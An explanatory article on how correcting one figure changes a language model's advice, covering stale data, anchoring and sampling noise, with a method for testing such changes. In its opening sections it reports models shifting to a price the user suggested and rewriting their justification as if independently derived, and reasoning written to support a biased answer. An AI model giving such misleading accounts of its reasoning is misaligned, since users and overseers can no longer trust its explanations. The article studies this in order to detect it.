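# How one corrected number can change a language model's recommendation: outdated data, anchoring and unstable answers

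## What it means for a recommendation to depend on one number

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that produces text in response to text. People ask these programs what to buy, what to charge and how much to invest, and the answer often depends on a few figures in the question. Changing one of those figures can change the answer a great deal. Sometimes that change is warranted, but sometimes it comes from a fault that is hard to see in a single conversation.

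In an invented example, a user tells a model that a company's shares trade at $100 and asks whether to buy them. The model values the shares at $150 each, writes a few paragraphs about growth and competitors, and advises buying. The user then notices a mistake and tells the model that the price has been $180 all along. The model now values the shares at $270 each and again advises buying.

Either answer would be acceptable alone, but the two are hard to defend together. A share's value depends mainly on the money the company will earn for its owners, and the correction gave no new information about that. If $150 was a sound valuation, a share at $180 is too expensive and the advice should have reversed. If $270 is sound, the first valuation was $120 too low and the reasons given for it were worth little. Price and valuation both rose by exactly 80 per cent, as though the model had added half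 to whatever price the prompt contained.

Raising the estimate when the market price is higher is partly defensible. Other investors have studied the company too, so a higher price is some evidence of a higher value, and a tester can work out roughly how much weight to give it. But that evidence would normally bring the estimate closer to the market price. It doesn't justify an estimate that is always 50 per cent above the price.

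A model's written reasons won't show that its recommendation depends on one number, because the reasons change along with the number. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked two models to recommend selling prices and then suggested a different price. Claude Haiku 4.5 often moved to the suggested price and rewrote its justification as if it had arrived at that price through independent analysis. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a related pattern in pairs of yes-or-no questions that can't both have the same answer. Models often wrote reasoning that supported a biased answer instead of leading to one. A model may reach its conclusion early in the text and then build the argument to fit it.

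### Where the figures in an answer come from

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This is called sampling, and it is why, as *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) notes, running the same prompt again may give a different result.

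Two runs of the same prompt can differ in their argument as well as in the final figure. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), one model call wrote advice in words and a second call converted it into quantities. Most of the variation in the quantities came from writing new advice for the same prompt rather than from the conversion.

The probability of each token depends on the model's internal weights and its context. During training, the developer adjusts the weights on a very large body of text, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. The context is all the text the model is given at that moment: the user's message, the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, search results, the output of tools such as a price feed, and any notes that the software has stored from previous sessions. This text is usually called the prompt. An input is any figure or fact in the prompt that the answer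 may draw on, and a correction replaces a wrong or outdated input with the right one while everything else stays the same.

In a chat, though, a correction usually adds to the context without replacing the old figure. After the user gives the $180 price, the context still contains the earlier $100 figure and the answer based on it. Only starting a new conversation or editing the original message removes the old figure.

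A language model's training stops at a cutoff date. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for its current Claude models, so in December 2026 their training lacks about half a year of prices, laws and company results. A model's knowledge can also fall off before its declared cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the date at which accuracy fell. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it fell in September 2023, although OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024. The model's own output put the cutoff at September 2021, so on this evidence, asking a model is a poor way to find out how recent its knowledge is.

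Anything later has to come from the context. Search helps if the model runs one and gets good results, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may not recognise a question as time-sensitive, or may retrieve incomplete results. A thread on the Straight Dope message board, *Claude admitted lying to me*, describes a real case similar to that of the invented share. Claude had used a price of $21.71 for shares in the company QXO until the user supplied the correct one, $13.40. Claude said the wrong price came from a single search result, and that other results in the same search had shown prices between $13 and $17. This is one anecdote, and Claude's explanation is itself generated text, so it can't establish what went wrong. It does show that one wrong figure can persist through a conversation until somebody happens to check it.

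### Four causes of a changed answer

When an answer changes after a correction, or changes less than it should, there are four possible causes. They can act together.

A recommendation may depend on a number because the number is relevant to the decision. Someone selling jam asks a model what to charge for a jar that costs $3 to make, then finds that the real cost is $5. The recommended price should rise, and a model that left it unchanged would be wrong. The warranted change is the change that a correction justifies, worked out before anyone runs the model.

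Financial advice shows why it is important to measure how much a recommendation depends on one answer. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, gave seven current models the profiles of 800 real US households and altered only the client's answer to a question about willingness to take risk. Changing that answer moved the recommended share of savings in stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model, but a client would see only the portfolio for the answer they gave. A client's attitude to risk should affect the advice, but 41 per cent of households in the underlying survey chose a different answer when interviewers asked again two years later, so the models were relying heavily on an answer that people do not give consistently.

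A stale value is a figure or fact that was once true but has since been superseded. For example, somebody filling in a delivery form might ask a model which province a Vietnamese town belongs to and get the answer that was right before the administrative reform of 2025. The model may give a stale value even if it knows the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) found that most of the models that knew the new map still used the old one by default, so they would look outdated to anyone who asked a plain question. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89 per cent of the time for one group of places that the reform had absorbed into others.

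A wrong address delays a parcel, but Pęzik and colleagues describe a case with more at stake. They indirectly asked an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The answer relied on outdated US standards with higher, less protective thresholds. It did not indicate that 15 had been the European Union's limit since February 2024, or that its information might be out of date.

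A number may influence a model's answer without being evidence for it. Suppose a user asks for the price of a second-hand bicycle and mentions that it is in storage locker 900, and the model gives a higher estimate than it would have for locker 90. A number that draws an estimate towards itself is called an anchor, whether or not it is informative. Experimenters measure its effect by varying the anchor and comparing the estimates.

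A model's answer can also depend on something other than a number, such as the clothes in a photograph. *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) showed models photographs of the same cheap necklace worn with different clothes. When both pictures appeared in one conversation, Claude priced the necklace 1.48 times as high in the formal photograph as in one taken in a yard. For GPT-5.6 the ratio was 1.10. The result for Claude comes from only 12 sessions, and Claude never identified the two necklaces as the same object. Clothes are also arguably evidence of a necklace's value, though weak evidence, because people tend to wear their better jewellery to formal occasions.

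Finally, the answer might have changed even if the number had stayed the same. A user who asks for a weekly food budget on Monday might get $110, then get $125 from the same prompt on Tuesday, because the model samples a new answer each time. The baseline is the spread of answers when an identical prompt runs many times, and a change in an input has no demonstrable effect unless the answers move by more than the baseline can explain. In the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, repeating the same prompt moved the advised stock share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so chance could not account for the changes of 24 to 35 points. A user comparing two chats doesn't know the baseline, which might be much wider on another task.

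One pair of answers isn't enough to separate these causes. In the invented case, the rise from $150 to $270 might combine a small warranted change, a large pull from the new price and some random variation. The causes can also offset one another. A stale value holds an answer back after a correction, while an anchor can push it too far, so when both are present the answer may be close to the right figure even though neither effect is warranted.

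### Estimates, recommendations and stable views

The advice on the invented share was "buy" every time, so anyone who checked only the advice would have found the model consistent.

An estimate is the value the model gives for a quantity, here what the share is worth. A recommendation is the action it advises based on that estimate. A decision rule, such as "buy if the share is worth more than it costs", connects the two. Because such rules have thresholds, the size of a change in the estimate doesn't determine whether the recommendation changes. If the price is $180, moving the estimate from $179 to $181 reverses the advice. In the story, the estimate moved by $120 and the advice stayed the same. A tester therefore has to record both the estimate and the recommendation.

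If a model's advice rests on a usable judgement, that judgement ought to show up across different ways of asking. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this by giving each model 16 prompts about every case. Some prompts asked how likely something was, such as a patient having chronic kidney disease, and others asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to order a test. The paper then checked whether a single inferred number, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers that had been held back. For the most capable models, that number ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less coherent, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was presented as a bet. This is decent evidence that strong models can have a stable judgement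 behind their answers, but it comes from yes-or-no questions, and a valuation in dollars has no fixed scale to keep it stable.

A stable view is an estimate, with reasons, that varies no more than the baseline when the question is reworded, reordered or asked in a new session. It should still change in response to real evidence. If the model had held a stable view of the invented company at about $150, it would have responded to the correction to $180 by advising against buying, or by raising its estimate modestly and explaining what the market might know.

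A model's confidence in a belief is a poor indicator of how stable that belief is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) defines a stable belief as one that remains probable when considered alongside the other claims the model has not ruled out. In the paper's example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but its belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

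A model's views can also change over a long conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that the stated beliefs of GPT-5, an older model, shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Opinions on ethics may well change more easily than valuations, but a view that a tester finds in the first message of a session may still have changed by the twentieth.

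### Who relies on such answers, and what to ask of them

In a June 2026 YouGov survey, 14 per cent of Americans who manage their investments without a current adviser used AI tools to learn about products or strategies. Among those in Generation Z, the youngest adults, 25 per cent did. Of those who used AI, 54 per cent were very or extremely confident in managing their own investments, compared with 35 per cent of all investors without a current adviser. YouGov notes that the survey cannot show whether using AI made people more confident or confident people were more willing to try it.

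Most companies that set prices are at an earlier stage. McKinsey's *B2B pricing* reports that the vast majority of the pricing leaders it surveyed expected to adopt generative AI or AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) within one to three years, but only about 5 to 10 per cent had fully scaled agents for any use. McKinsey foresees agents that draft contract renewals, approve price adjustments within set limits and send the offer to the customer. An offer based on a wrong unit cost could then reach the customer before any employee had read the reasoning behind it.

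According to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81 per cent of US physicians use AI professionally, most commonly to summarise research and write up care. Nearly 40 per cent use it to summarise research and standards of care, the association found. A standard of care often depends on a threshold, such as the limit for lead in blood.

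Anyone testing such a system or deciding whether to rely on it needs answers to the questions below. Their order matters most at the start, because people who have already read a fluent answer from the model can easily find reasons why the recommendation changed by the right amount.

1. How far should the answer move when this input changes, and in which direction?
2. Does the comparison alter this one input and nothing else, and how wide is the baseline?
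3. After a correction, does every part of the answer use the new figure?
4. Does a number with no bearing on the question move the estimate?
5. What happens when the user suggests a figure, or objects, after the model has answered?
6. Does the same estimate come back under other wordings and in new sessions, and does the recommendation follow from it?
7. If one number has too much influence, where does that influence come from, and what reduces it without making the model ignore good evidence?

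## Working out how much the answer should change

A large change in a recommendation can be correct. The jam seller who finds that a jar costs $5 to make, not $3, should charge more, but how much more depends on the pricing rule. Suppose the model first recommended a price of $6. A seller who charges twice the cost would raise the price to $10, while one who adds a fixed $3 to each jar would raise it to $8. A seller who wants the most profit, and who loses the same number of customers with every extra dollar on the price, should pass on half of the cost increase and charge $7. Each rule fits the original $6, so a tester who hasn't chosen one in advance can't tell whether a new price of $10 is right or $3 too high.

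### Measuring a change as an elasticity

Elasticity puts the warranted change and the observed change on the same scale. It is the percentage change in the answer for each one per cent change in the input. For large changes, testers should calculate it from natural logarithms:

elasticity = ln(answer₂ / answer₁) / ln(input₂ / input₁)

An elasticity of 0 means the answer did not change, and an elasticity of 1 means it changed in the same proportion as the input. For the jam, the warranted elasticity is 1 under the doubling rule, 0.56 under the fixed margin and 0.30 under the profit-maximising rule.

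Ordinary percentages give different results depending on which value comes first. If a share price goes from $100 to $180 and the estimate goes from $150 to $201, the price rises by 80 per cent and the estimate by 34 per cent, a ratio of 0.43. If both changes are reversed, the ratio is 0.57. The logarithmic formula gives 0.5 in both directions.

The formula only works for positive numbers. An elasticity measured over one range may also be wrong for another, so a tester should report the two input values with it.

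### The share when its value is fixed

Suppose the invented company is worth $150 a share and its market price carries no information about that value. The warranted elasticity of the estimate is then 0, meaning that the estimate should not change when the price does. The advice should still reverse between a price of $100 and one of $180, because a buyer stands to gain 50 per cent at the first and lose 17 per cent at the second.

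The model instead moved its estimate to $270. Since ln(270/150) equals ln(180/100), the elasticity is 1. A model that keeps its 50 per cent upside this way has no independent valuation of the company and would recommend buying at any price the user typed.

Professional research can keep the two steps apart. At the investment research firm Morningstar, analysts estimate a share's fair value from the cash they expect the company to generate. Every trading day, the firm compares that value with the market price and recalculates the share's rating of one to five stars (Morningstar, 2020). A new price can therefore change the rating the same day, while the fair value stays the same until an analyst revises it.

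Morningstar's *UCB SA*, a report on a drug company, gives the cutoffs for the star ratings. For a company of medium uncertainty, a share gets five stars below 70 per cent of fair value, four below 90 per cent, two above 110 per cent and one above 135 per cent. With fair value at $150, the invented share gets five stars at $100 and two at $180. With the model's fair value of $270, it would get five stars at both prices.

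### How far a price is evidence of value

In practice a market price carries some information about value, so the warranted elasticity is above 0. Black (1986), in *Noise*, treated a share's price as a noisy estimate of its value. Multiplying the company's earnings by a suitable ratio gives a second noisy estimate, which adds information as long as some traders ignore earnings. Black proposed calling a market efficient if prices lie between half and twice the true value, though he admitted that the factor of 2 was arbitrary. He thought almost all markets met that standard at least 90 per cent of the time.

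If both estimates are noisy, the sensible thing is to average them. Give the price a weight w and everything else the remaining weight, in logarithms:

ln(estimate) = (1 − w) × ln(value implied by other evidence) + w × ln(price)

When only the price changes, the estimate's elasticity is w. With w = 0.3, correcting the price from $100 to $180 should multiply the $150 estimate by 1.8 to the power 0.3, giving about $179. This is almost equal to the market price, so the right advice is to hold. A tester who assumed an elasticity of 0 would mark this answer as an error.

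The model's first answer limits how far a tester can excuse the $270 by choosing a higher weight for the price. If the model values a $100 share at $150, its other evidence must point well above $100, and the more weight the price gets, the more extreme that evidence has to be. The table shows how extreme it must be at several weights, along with the star rating for a company of medium uncertainty.

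| Weight on price (w) | Value implied by other evidence | Warranted estimate at $180 | Gap from price | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150 | $150 | −17% | 2 |
| 0.3 | $178 | $179 | −1% | 3 |
| 0.5 | $225 | $201 | +12% | 4 |
| 0.9 | $5,767 | $255 | +41% | 4 |

At a weight of 0.9 on the market price, the other evidence would have to imply a share value of nearly $5,800. At a weight of 1 no figure works, because an investor who trusted the market completely would see no upside at either price, valuing the share at $100 before the correction and $180 after it. So an investor who trusts the market enough to justify an elasticity near 1 can hardly justify disagreeing with it by 50 per cent.

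If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the best value of w, the weight on the market's estimate, depends on their relative size. Equally accurate estimates give w = 0.5, and w = 0.3 is right when the typical error in the other evidence is about two-thirds of the market's. Assuming a chatbot's other evidence is that much more accurate than the market is generous, because the chatbot has read the same public documents as everyone else.

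A tester also needs to know whether the original $150 already took the price into account. The table assumes that it did. If $150 came from a prompt that left the price out, then with w = 0.3 the estimate should be $133 when the prompt includes a price of $100, and $158 when the price is $180. The elasticity is still 0.3, but now the share looks too expensive at $180, so the model should advise against buying. The tester can easily find out which case applies by asking for a valuation with no price in the prompt.

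*Equity Valuation Without DCF* (Cho, Polk and Rogers, 2026) makes the strongest argument for giving the market price a heavy weight. Discounted cash flow (DCF), the textbook valuation method, adds up a company's future cash after reducing each amount for the wait and the risk. Cho, Polk and Rogers instead start from the market price and add the present value of expected returns beyond fair compensation for the share's risk. This correction is usually small compared with the price, so errors in estimating it affect the valuation less. In their calibrated example, the standard error was about 6.5 times smaller than for a DCF valuation. They also report that Morningstar's fair values failed to identify underpriced shares between 2001 and 2024, and tended to be too high for shares that had recently done well.

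This seriously challenges the assumption that a good valuation ignores the price, but it doesn't support a fixed 50 per cent upside. Cho and colleagues found that undervalued companies tended to have low prices relative to the book value in their accounts. If the price rises while the accounts stay the same, a company looks less like one of these, so its estimated discount should normally shrink.

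Human analysts, however, often do something close to what the model did. Ben-David and Chinco (2024), in *Expected EPS × Trailing P/E*, read 513 analyst reports on large companies and found that most analysts multiplied expected earnings per share by the company's past price-to-earnings ratio. In one report, a JP Morgan analyst expected Home Depot to earn $11.50 a share, multiplied that by a three-year average ratio of about 21, and set a target of $241. If Home Depot's share price had been 80 per cent higher throughout those years, with the same earnings, the ratio and the target would also have been 80 per cent higher, which is an elasticity of 1.

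Those targets are forecasts of next year's price, though, and Ben-David and Chinco show that the method can be right on average if other investors also price shares by looking backwards. So how much the answer should change depends on what the user asked for. A model could defend $270 as a 12-month price target by forecasting that earnings will grow by half, but it could not defend $270 that way as an estimate of what the company is worth, because using the past ratio means assuming that the market was right.

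A model can agree with professionals without having given a figure the right weight. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) had models forecast companies' earnings per share with and without a common anchor. With the anchor, the share of forecasts inside the range of analysts' forecasts rose from 41.1 to 59.5 per cent, but the average error also rose when measured against the earnings companies later reported.

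### Corrections that should change the answer a lot

Some formulas warrant changes much larger than the correction itself. If a company will pay its owners C next year, the payment grows at a rate g forever, and investors require a return r, the company is worth

V = C / (r − g)

If C = $5 and r = 8 per cent, the share is worth $5 / 0.03, or $167, with growth of 5 per cent, and $5 / 0.01, or $500, with growth of 7 per cent. Correcting growth by two percentage points therefore triples the value, an elasticity of about 3.3. A model that raised its estimate by only a third would look steady, but the new estimate would be far too low.

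The reason is that value depends on the gap between r and g, which has shrunk from three points to one. *Closure in Valuation*, a textbook chapter, warns that no input can affect a cash-flow valuation more than the long-run growth rate, and that analysts often use it to make a valuation fit their biases. It adds that no company can outgrow its economy forever, so as a rule of thumb the growth rate should not exceed the riskless interest rate. Permanent growth of 7 per cent would usually break that rule. The best response to such a correction might be to give the $500 valuation and question the 7 per cent growth rate. A tester should decide in advance whether that counts as a pass.

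Companies usually have to pay for growth, which further complicates the calculation. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, gives the example of a company with $100 million of operating income after tax and a 10 per cent cost of capital. If its new investments also return 10 per cent, the company is worth $1,000 million whether it grows at 0 or 3 per cent a year, because the extra growth costs as much as it adds to the value. If they return only 6 per cent, raising growth from 0 to 3 per cent lowers the value to $714 million.

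The same reasoning applies to the $167 share. Suppose the company's new investments earn 8 per cent, the return that investors require. To grow at 7 per cent instead of 5, the company must keep back more of its earnings, so next year's payment falls from $5 to $1.67. Dividing $1.67 by 0.01 gives $167 again. The share's value should therefore triple if the payment stays at $5, but should not change if the company must fund the growth at that return. Damodaran, in *Myth 5.3*, warns against changing one input in this formula while holding the others constant. A test can still do that, but its prompt must state that the payment stays at $5. Otherwise a model that correctly accounts for the cost of growth will fail the test.

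Portfolio advice can be just as sensitive. A simple rule for the fraction f of savings to put in shares is

f = (μ − r) / σ²

where μ is the expected return on shares, r is now the riskless interest rate and σ is the standard deviation of the return on shares, a measure of how widely it varies. With r = 4 per cent and σ = 20 per cent, an expected return of 7 per cent gives 0.03 / 0.04, or 75 per cent in shares. Correct the expected return to 5 per cent and the answer is 25 per cent. The elasticity is again about 3.3, because here too a gap of three points has become a gap of one.

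This simple rule is a special case of the Merton share, which also divides by the investor's risk aversion (Elm Wealth, 2024). The simple rule sets risk aversion to 1. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold half as much, so the same correction would move the holding from 37.5 to 12.5 per cent. The elasticity is the same, but the holding changes by 25 percentage points instead of 50.

In the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, a different answer about risk moved the advised stock share by 24 to 35 percentage points. Under the formula, with an expected return of 7 per cent, raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 lowers the holding by 37.5 points. Changes of the size they measured may therefore be warranted if the client's answer is reliable.

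When there are many investments to choose from, a portfolio's holdings can change dramatically while its quality hardly changes. In *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, Best and Grauer (1991) calculated the portfolios with the best trade-off between expected return and risk, without allowing negative holdings. A surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return removed half of the others from the portfolio, yet the portfolio's expected return and risk were virtually the same as before. Someone testing a model's portfolio should therefore compare expected return and risk as well as the holdings.

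### Thresholds

A tiny correction can rightly reverse a recommendation if the decision was already close. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), guidance for British civil servants, shows how to calculate a switching value, which is the value an input would have to reach for an option to stop being worthwhile. Its invented example is a project that needs an initial investment of £2 million and has benefits of £3.540 million and running costs of £0.958 million, both in today's money. Subtracting the running costs from the benefits gives a switching value of £2.582 million for the investment.

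Correcting the investment from £2 million to £2.5 million should therefore not change the advice, even though it removes about 86 per cent of the project's net value. The advice should reverse if the correction is from £2.58 million to £2.59 million. Elasticity isn't useful in that second case because the net value becomes negative. A tester can instead compare the changes in pounds, since each extra pound of investment should lower the net value by one pound.

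Switching values also show which corrections are worth testing. If the old and corrected inputs are both on the same side of the switching value, a model that always gives the same advice will pass. A good test includes a pair with one input on each side, far enough apart that ordinary variation between runs doesn't decide the result.

The right threshold depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Morningstar requires a 30 per cent discount for five stars at medium uncertainty, 50 per cent when uncertainty is very high and 75 per cent when it is extreme. For a company of very high uncertainty that is worth $150 a share, correcting the price from $100 to $180 would lower the rating only from four stars to three. The right answers might then be "buy" before the correction and "hold" after it, whereas for a more predictable company they would be "buy" and "sell".

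### Inputs that should have no effect

Changing some inputs, such as the second-hand bicycle's locker number, should not change the answer at all. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that whether a change to a prompt preserves its meaning depends on the change, not on the model. The tester has to decide this by looking at the task, because a model's reaction to the locker number is not evidence that the number is relevant.

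*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) applies a strict version of this standard to physics problems. Each problem comes in four versions with the same correct answer but different irrelevant cues. The researchers measured the largest fall, compared with the basic version, in the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. An ideal solver would show no fall. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, they decided before the experiment to count a problem as sensitive if the fall reached roughly 39 per cent of the original probability.

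Relevance can also depend on the instructions. A company's name is normally useful to an investor, who may know about its products or a pending lawsuit. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), a model had to pick the 20 best-value shares from about 500 large US companies and rank them strictly by the financial data supplied. The name should then have no effect, so the experiment compared rankings made with and without the ticker symbols that identify the companies. The paper concludes that the model's prior knowledge overrode the supplied data. Without that instruction, some influence from prior knowledge would have been reasonable.

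### When no formula exists

Most advice has no agreed formula, but a tester can often set bounds on the answer. For the jam, the three pricing rules give $7, $8 and $10. A tester who accepts all three as reasonable can use $7 to $10 as the range and treat $6 or $12 as a failure.

Knowing the range an estimate falls in may be enough to settle the recommendation, even without an exact figure. In HM Treasury's example, a project's equipment costs could be 20 per cent higher in a bad scenario or 40 per cent higher in the worst. The net value would fall from £582,000 to £507,000 in the bad scenario and £432,000 in the worst. It stays positive throughout, so a correction to equipment costs within that range shouldn't make a model reject the project.

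If even bounds are too hard to set, it still helps to write down which way the answer should move. For example, a higher unit cost should not lower the recommended price of jam. This test is most useful for catching answers that move the wrong way. It is a weak test, since the model that raised its valuation to $270 would pass a rule that the estimate should not fall when the price rises.

A model's working can sometimes supply the missing formula. If it includes the cash flow, growth rate and discount rate behind a valuation, the tester can change one of them and recalculate. Models often leave out this working. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared AI-written investment reports with professional ones, all of which used discounted cash flow, and found that the AI reports lacked a stage-by-stage breakdown of present value, so a tester may have to ask for one. The recalculation shows whether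 the model follows its stated method, but the method could still be poor.

The remaining option is expert judgement. Morningstar asks its analysts for a bull case and a bear case, chosen so that they see a 25 per cent chance of the company doing better than the first and a 25 per cent chance of it doing worse than the second. A tester could ask experts for a similar range for the corrected answer. Each expert should write down a range before seeing the model's output or the other experts' figures, because any of those numbers could anchor their judgement. If the ranges are so wide that almost any answer would pass, the tester can't use that test case to judge the size of the change and should pick another.

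## Setting up a comparison that isolates one input

Once a tester has written down the warranted change, they can measure the actual change. For the invented share, they would compare the model's answers at a price of $100 with its answers at $180, keeping everything else the same.

### What to hold fixed

The tester should choose one exact model version and record it, because a product name such as ChatGPT covers several models and the developer can replace them at any time. Results from one product may not carry over to another. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times per product for each of two countries. The answers were lists of items such as consumer products or treatments. Switching AI products changed the list more than rerunning the same prompt did, and for 14 prompts, one AI product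 almost always began its list with an item that another never listed.

The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero it always picks the most probable token, so testers often use zero to make answers repeatable. Some newer models don't let testers set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many developers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept it. For such models, the tester should record the effort level, which controls how much reasoning the model does.

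Search is a bigger problem, because a model that can search may find another price and use it instead of the one in the prompt. The simplest solution is to turn search off and paste the same documents into every prompt. If real users will have search on, the tester should leave it on and accept more variation in the baseline.

Each run needs a fresh session with any memory feature turned off, unless the test is about the conversation itself, as in the pricing experiment by Cohen and Hage-Youssef. Shuffling the order of the runs also helps. If the tester runs all the $100 prompts on Monday and all the $180 prompts on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model will look like an effect of the price.

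Changing one input means changing one fact, along with every figure that follows from it. If the company earns $5 a share and the prompt gives a price-to-earnings ratio of 20, correcting the price to $180 makes the ratio 36. A prompt with the new price and the old ratio contradicts itself, and the tester can't know which figure the model used.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, so adding 4 twice leaves 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. A server processes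 requests from many users together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable, because they can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token. Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company changed the code so that server load no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed the server (42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test), and only someone who controls the server can make it.

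Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the comparison would still need a baseline. If every run of one prompt gave $150 and an extra comma changed that to $153, the comma would appear to have a real effect. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested a small older model, gpt-4o-mini, at temperature zero. About 24 per cent of runs produced distinct text when the prompts were identical, and 57 per cent did when the researchers altered the prompts slightly. Two different texts can still contain the same figure, so these percentages don't show how much a valuation would vary.

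A tester should use the same settings as real users and run the original prompt about 30 times for a first estimate of the baseline. A baseline measured on one question may be wrong for the next, because differences between individual prompts explained about two-thirds of the variation in stability in *Ask Again*, while topic, product and country together explained less than 5 per cent. Prompts written by the researchers gave more stable answers than prompts from existing collections, so a tester who writes tidy prompts may underestimate the baseline.

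### Five versions of the prompt

The basic prompt describes the invented company, gives the share price and asks for an estimate of value and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. It should ask for the reasoning first and both answers on a final line in a fixed format, so a program can collect them. The tester then writes five versions, called arms, and runs each many times.

| Arm | Price given | Other difference | Compare with | Warranted estimate |
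|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $100 | None | – | $150 |
| Corrected | $180 | None | Original | $179 |
| Old price visible | $180 | A note says an earlier draft wrongly gave $100 | Corrected | $179 |
| Irrelevant number | $100 | The office is at 180 Canal Street | Original | $150 |
| Reworded | $100 | Same facts in other words | Original | $150 |

The $179 assumes a weight of 0.3 on the market price, as before.

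The corrected arm replaces the old price, so it measures the response to the new figure alone. The arm with the old price visible is closer to a real conversation, and any difference between the two arms' results suggests that the model is still using the old price. The irrelevant-number arm puts 180 in a street address, where it has no bearing on value. To keep that change as small as possible, the other four prompts should also mention an office on Canal Street, without a number.

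The reworded arm needs several new wordings, because a single one might happen to give the same answer as the original. Seven wordings with nine runs each would show how much the estimate varies from one wording to another, and the effect of the correction can then be compared with that variation.

### How many runs

The number of runs needed in each arm depends on how much the estimates vary and on the smallest shift worth detecting:

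n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × sd² / d²

Here sd is the standard deviation of the baseline estimates and d is the smallest shift of interest. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of size d. If sd is $12 and d is $6, n is 63 runs per arm, or 315 for all five arms.

Detecting a shift of $3 would take 251 runs per arm, because halving d quadruples n. A shift of $30 would in theory take only three. A few runs are therefore enough to notice that a model has raised its estimate from $150 to $270, and most of the 63 are needed only to detect small effects, such as the influence of a street number. The standard deviation is also uncertain. If 30 trial runs give $12, the true figure could plausibly be $16, which would raise n to 112.

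For recommendations, the tester instead calculates a flip rate, which is the share of runs whose advice differs from the usual advice for the original prompt. If there are no flips in 30 runs, the true rate could still be about 10 per cent, because a model that flips one time in ten has a 4 per cent chance of showing none in 30. When there are no flips, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a rough upper limit on the true rate, so ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 runs.

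More runs may not show which answer a model gives most often when the top two are close. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tried to identify the item that each product most often listed first. Eight runs were almost always enough when that item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough about half the time, and 25 runs only about 60 per cent of the time. If a model advises "buy" in 52 per cent of runs and "hold" in 48, the tester should report both figures, because reporting only "buy" would mislead.

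All these runs concern one company, so a tester would have to repeat the comparison with other companies to make a claim about share recommendations in general. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend testing many prompts before and after a change.

### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for the share, with 63 runs in each arm.

| Arm | Median estimate | Mean estimate | Middle 90% of runs | Advice |
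|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $150 | $150 | $130–$170 | 63 buy |
| Corrected | $257 | $240 | $168–$300 | 42 buy, 21 hold |
| Old price visible | $247 | $227 | $143–$296 | 45 buy, 18 hold |
| Irrelevant number | $153 | $153 | $133–$173 | 63 buy |
| Reworded | $151 | $151 | $128–$174 | 63 buy |

The median is the middle estimate when the tester sorts the runs by size. An occasional absurd answer barely moves it, but the mean would rise by about $21 if one of 63 runs gave $1,500 instead of $150.

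The corrected arm's estimates fall into two clusters, so neither figure describes it well. In 42 runs the model gave about $270 and advised buying, and in the other 21 it gave about $180 and advised holding. The mean of $240 lies between the clusters and suggests an elasticity of 0.8, but the elasticity was about 1 in the $270 cluster and 0.3 in the $180 cluster. A third of the runs were almost exactly right, and the rest applied the 50 per cent upside. Only a plot of the individual estimates shows this split.

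Clusters like these occur in practice. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) ran each data science question 100 times on GPT-4o, an older model. On some of the harder tasks, the runs split almost evenly between fully correct answers and failures, so an average score of one half would wrongly suggest partly correct work.

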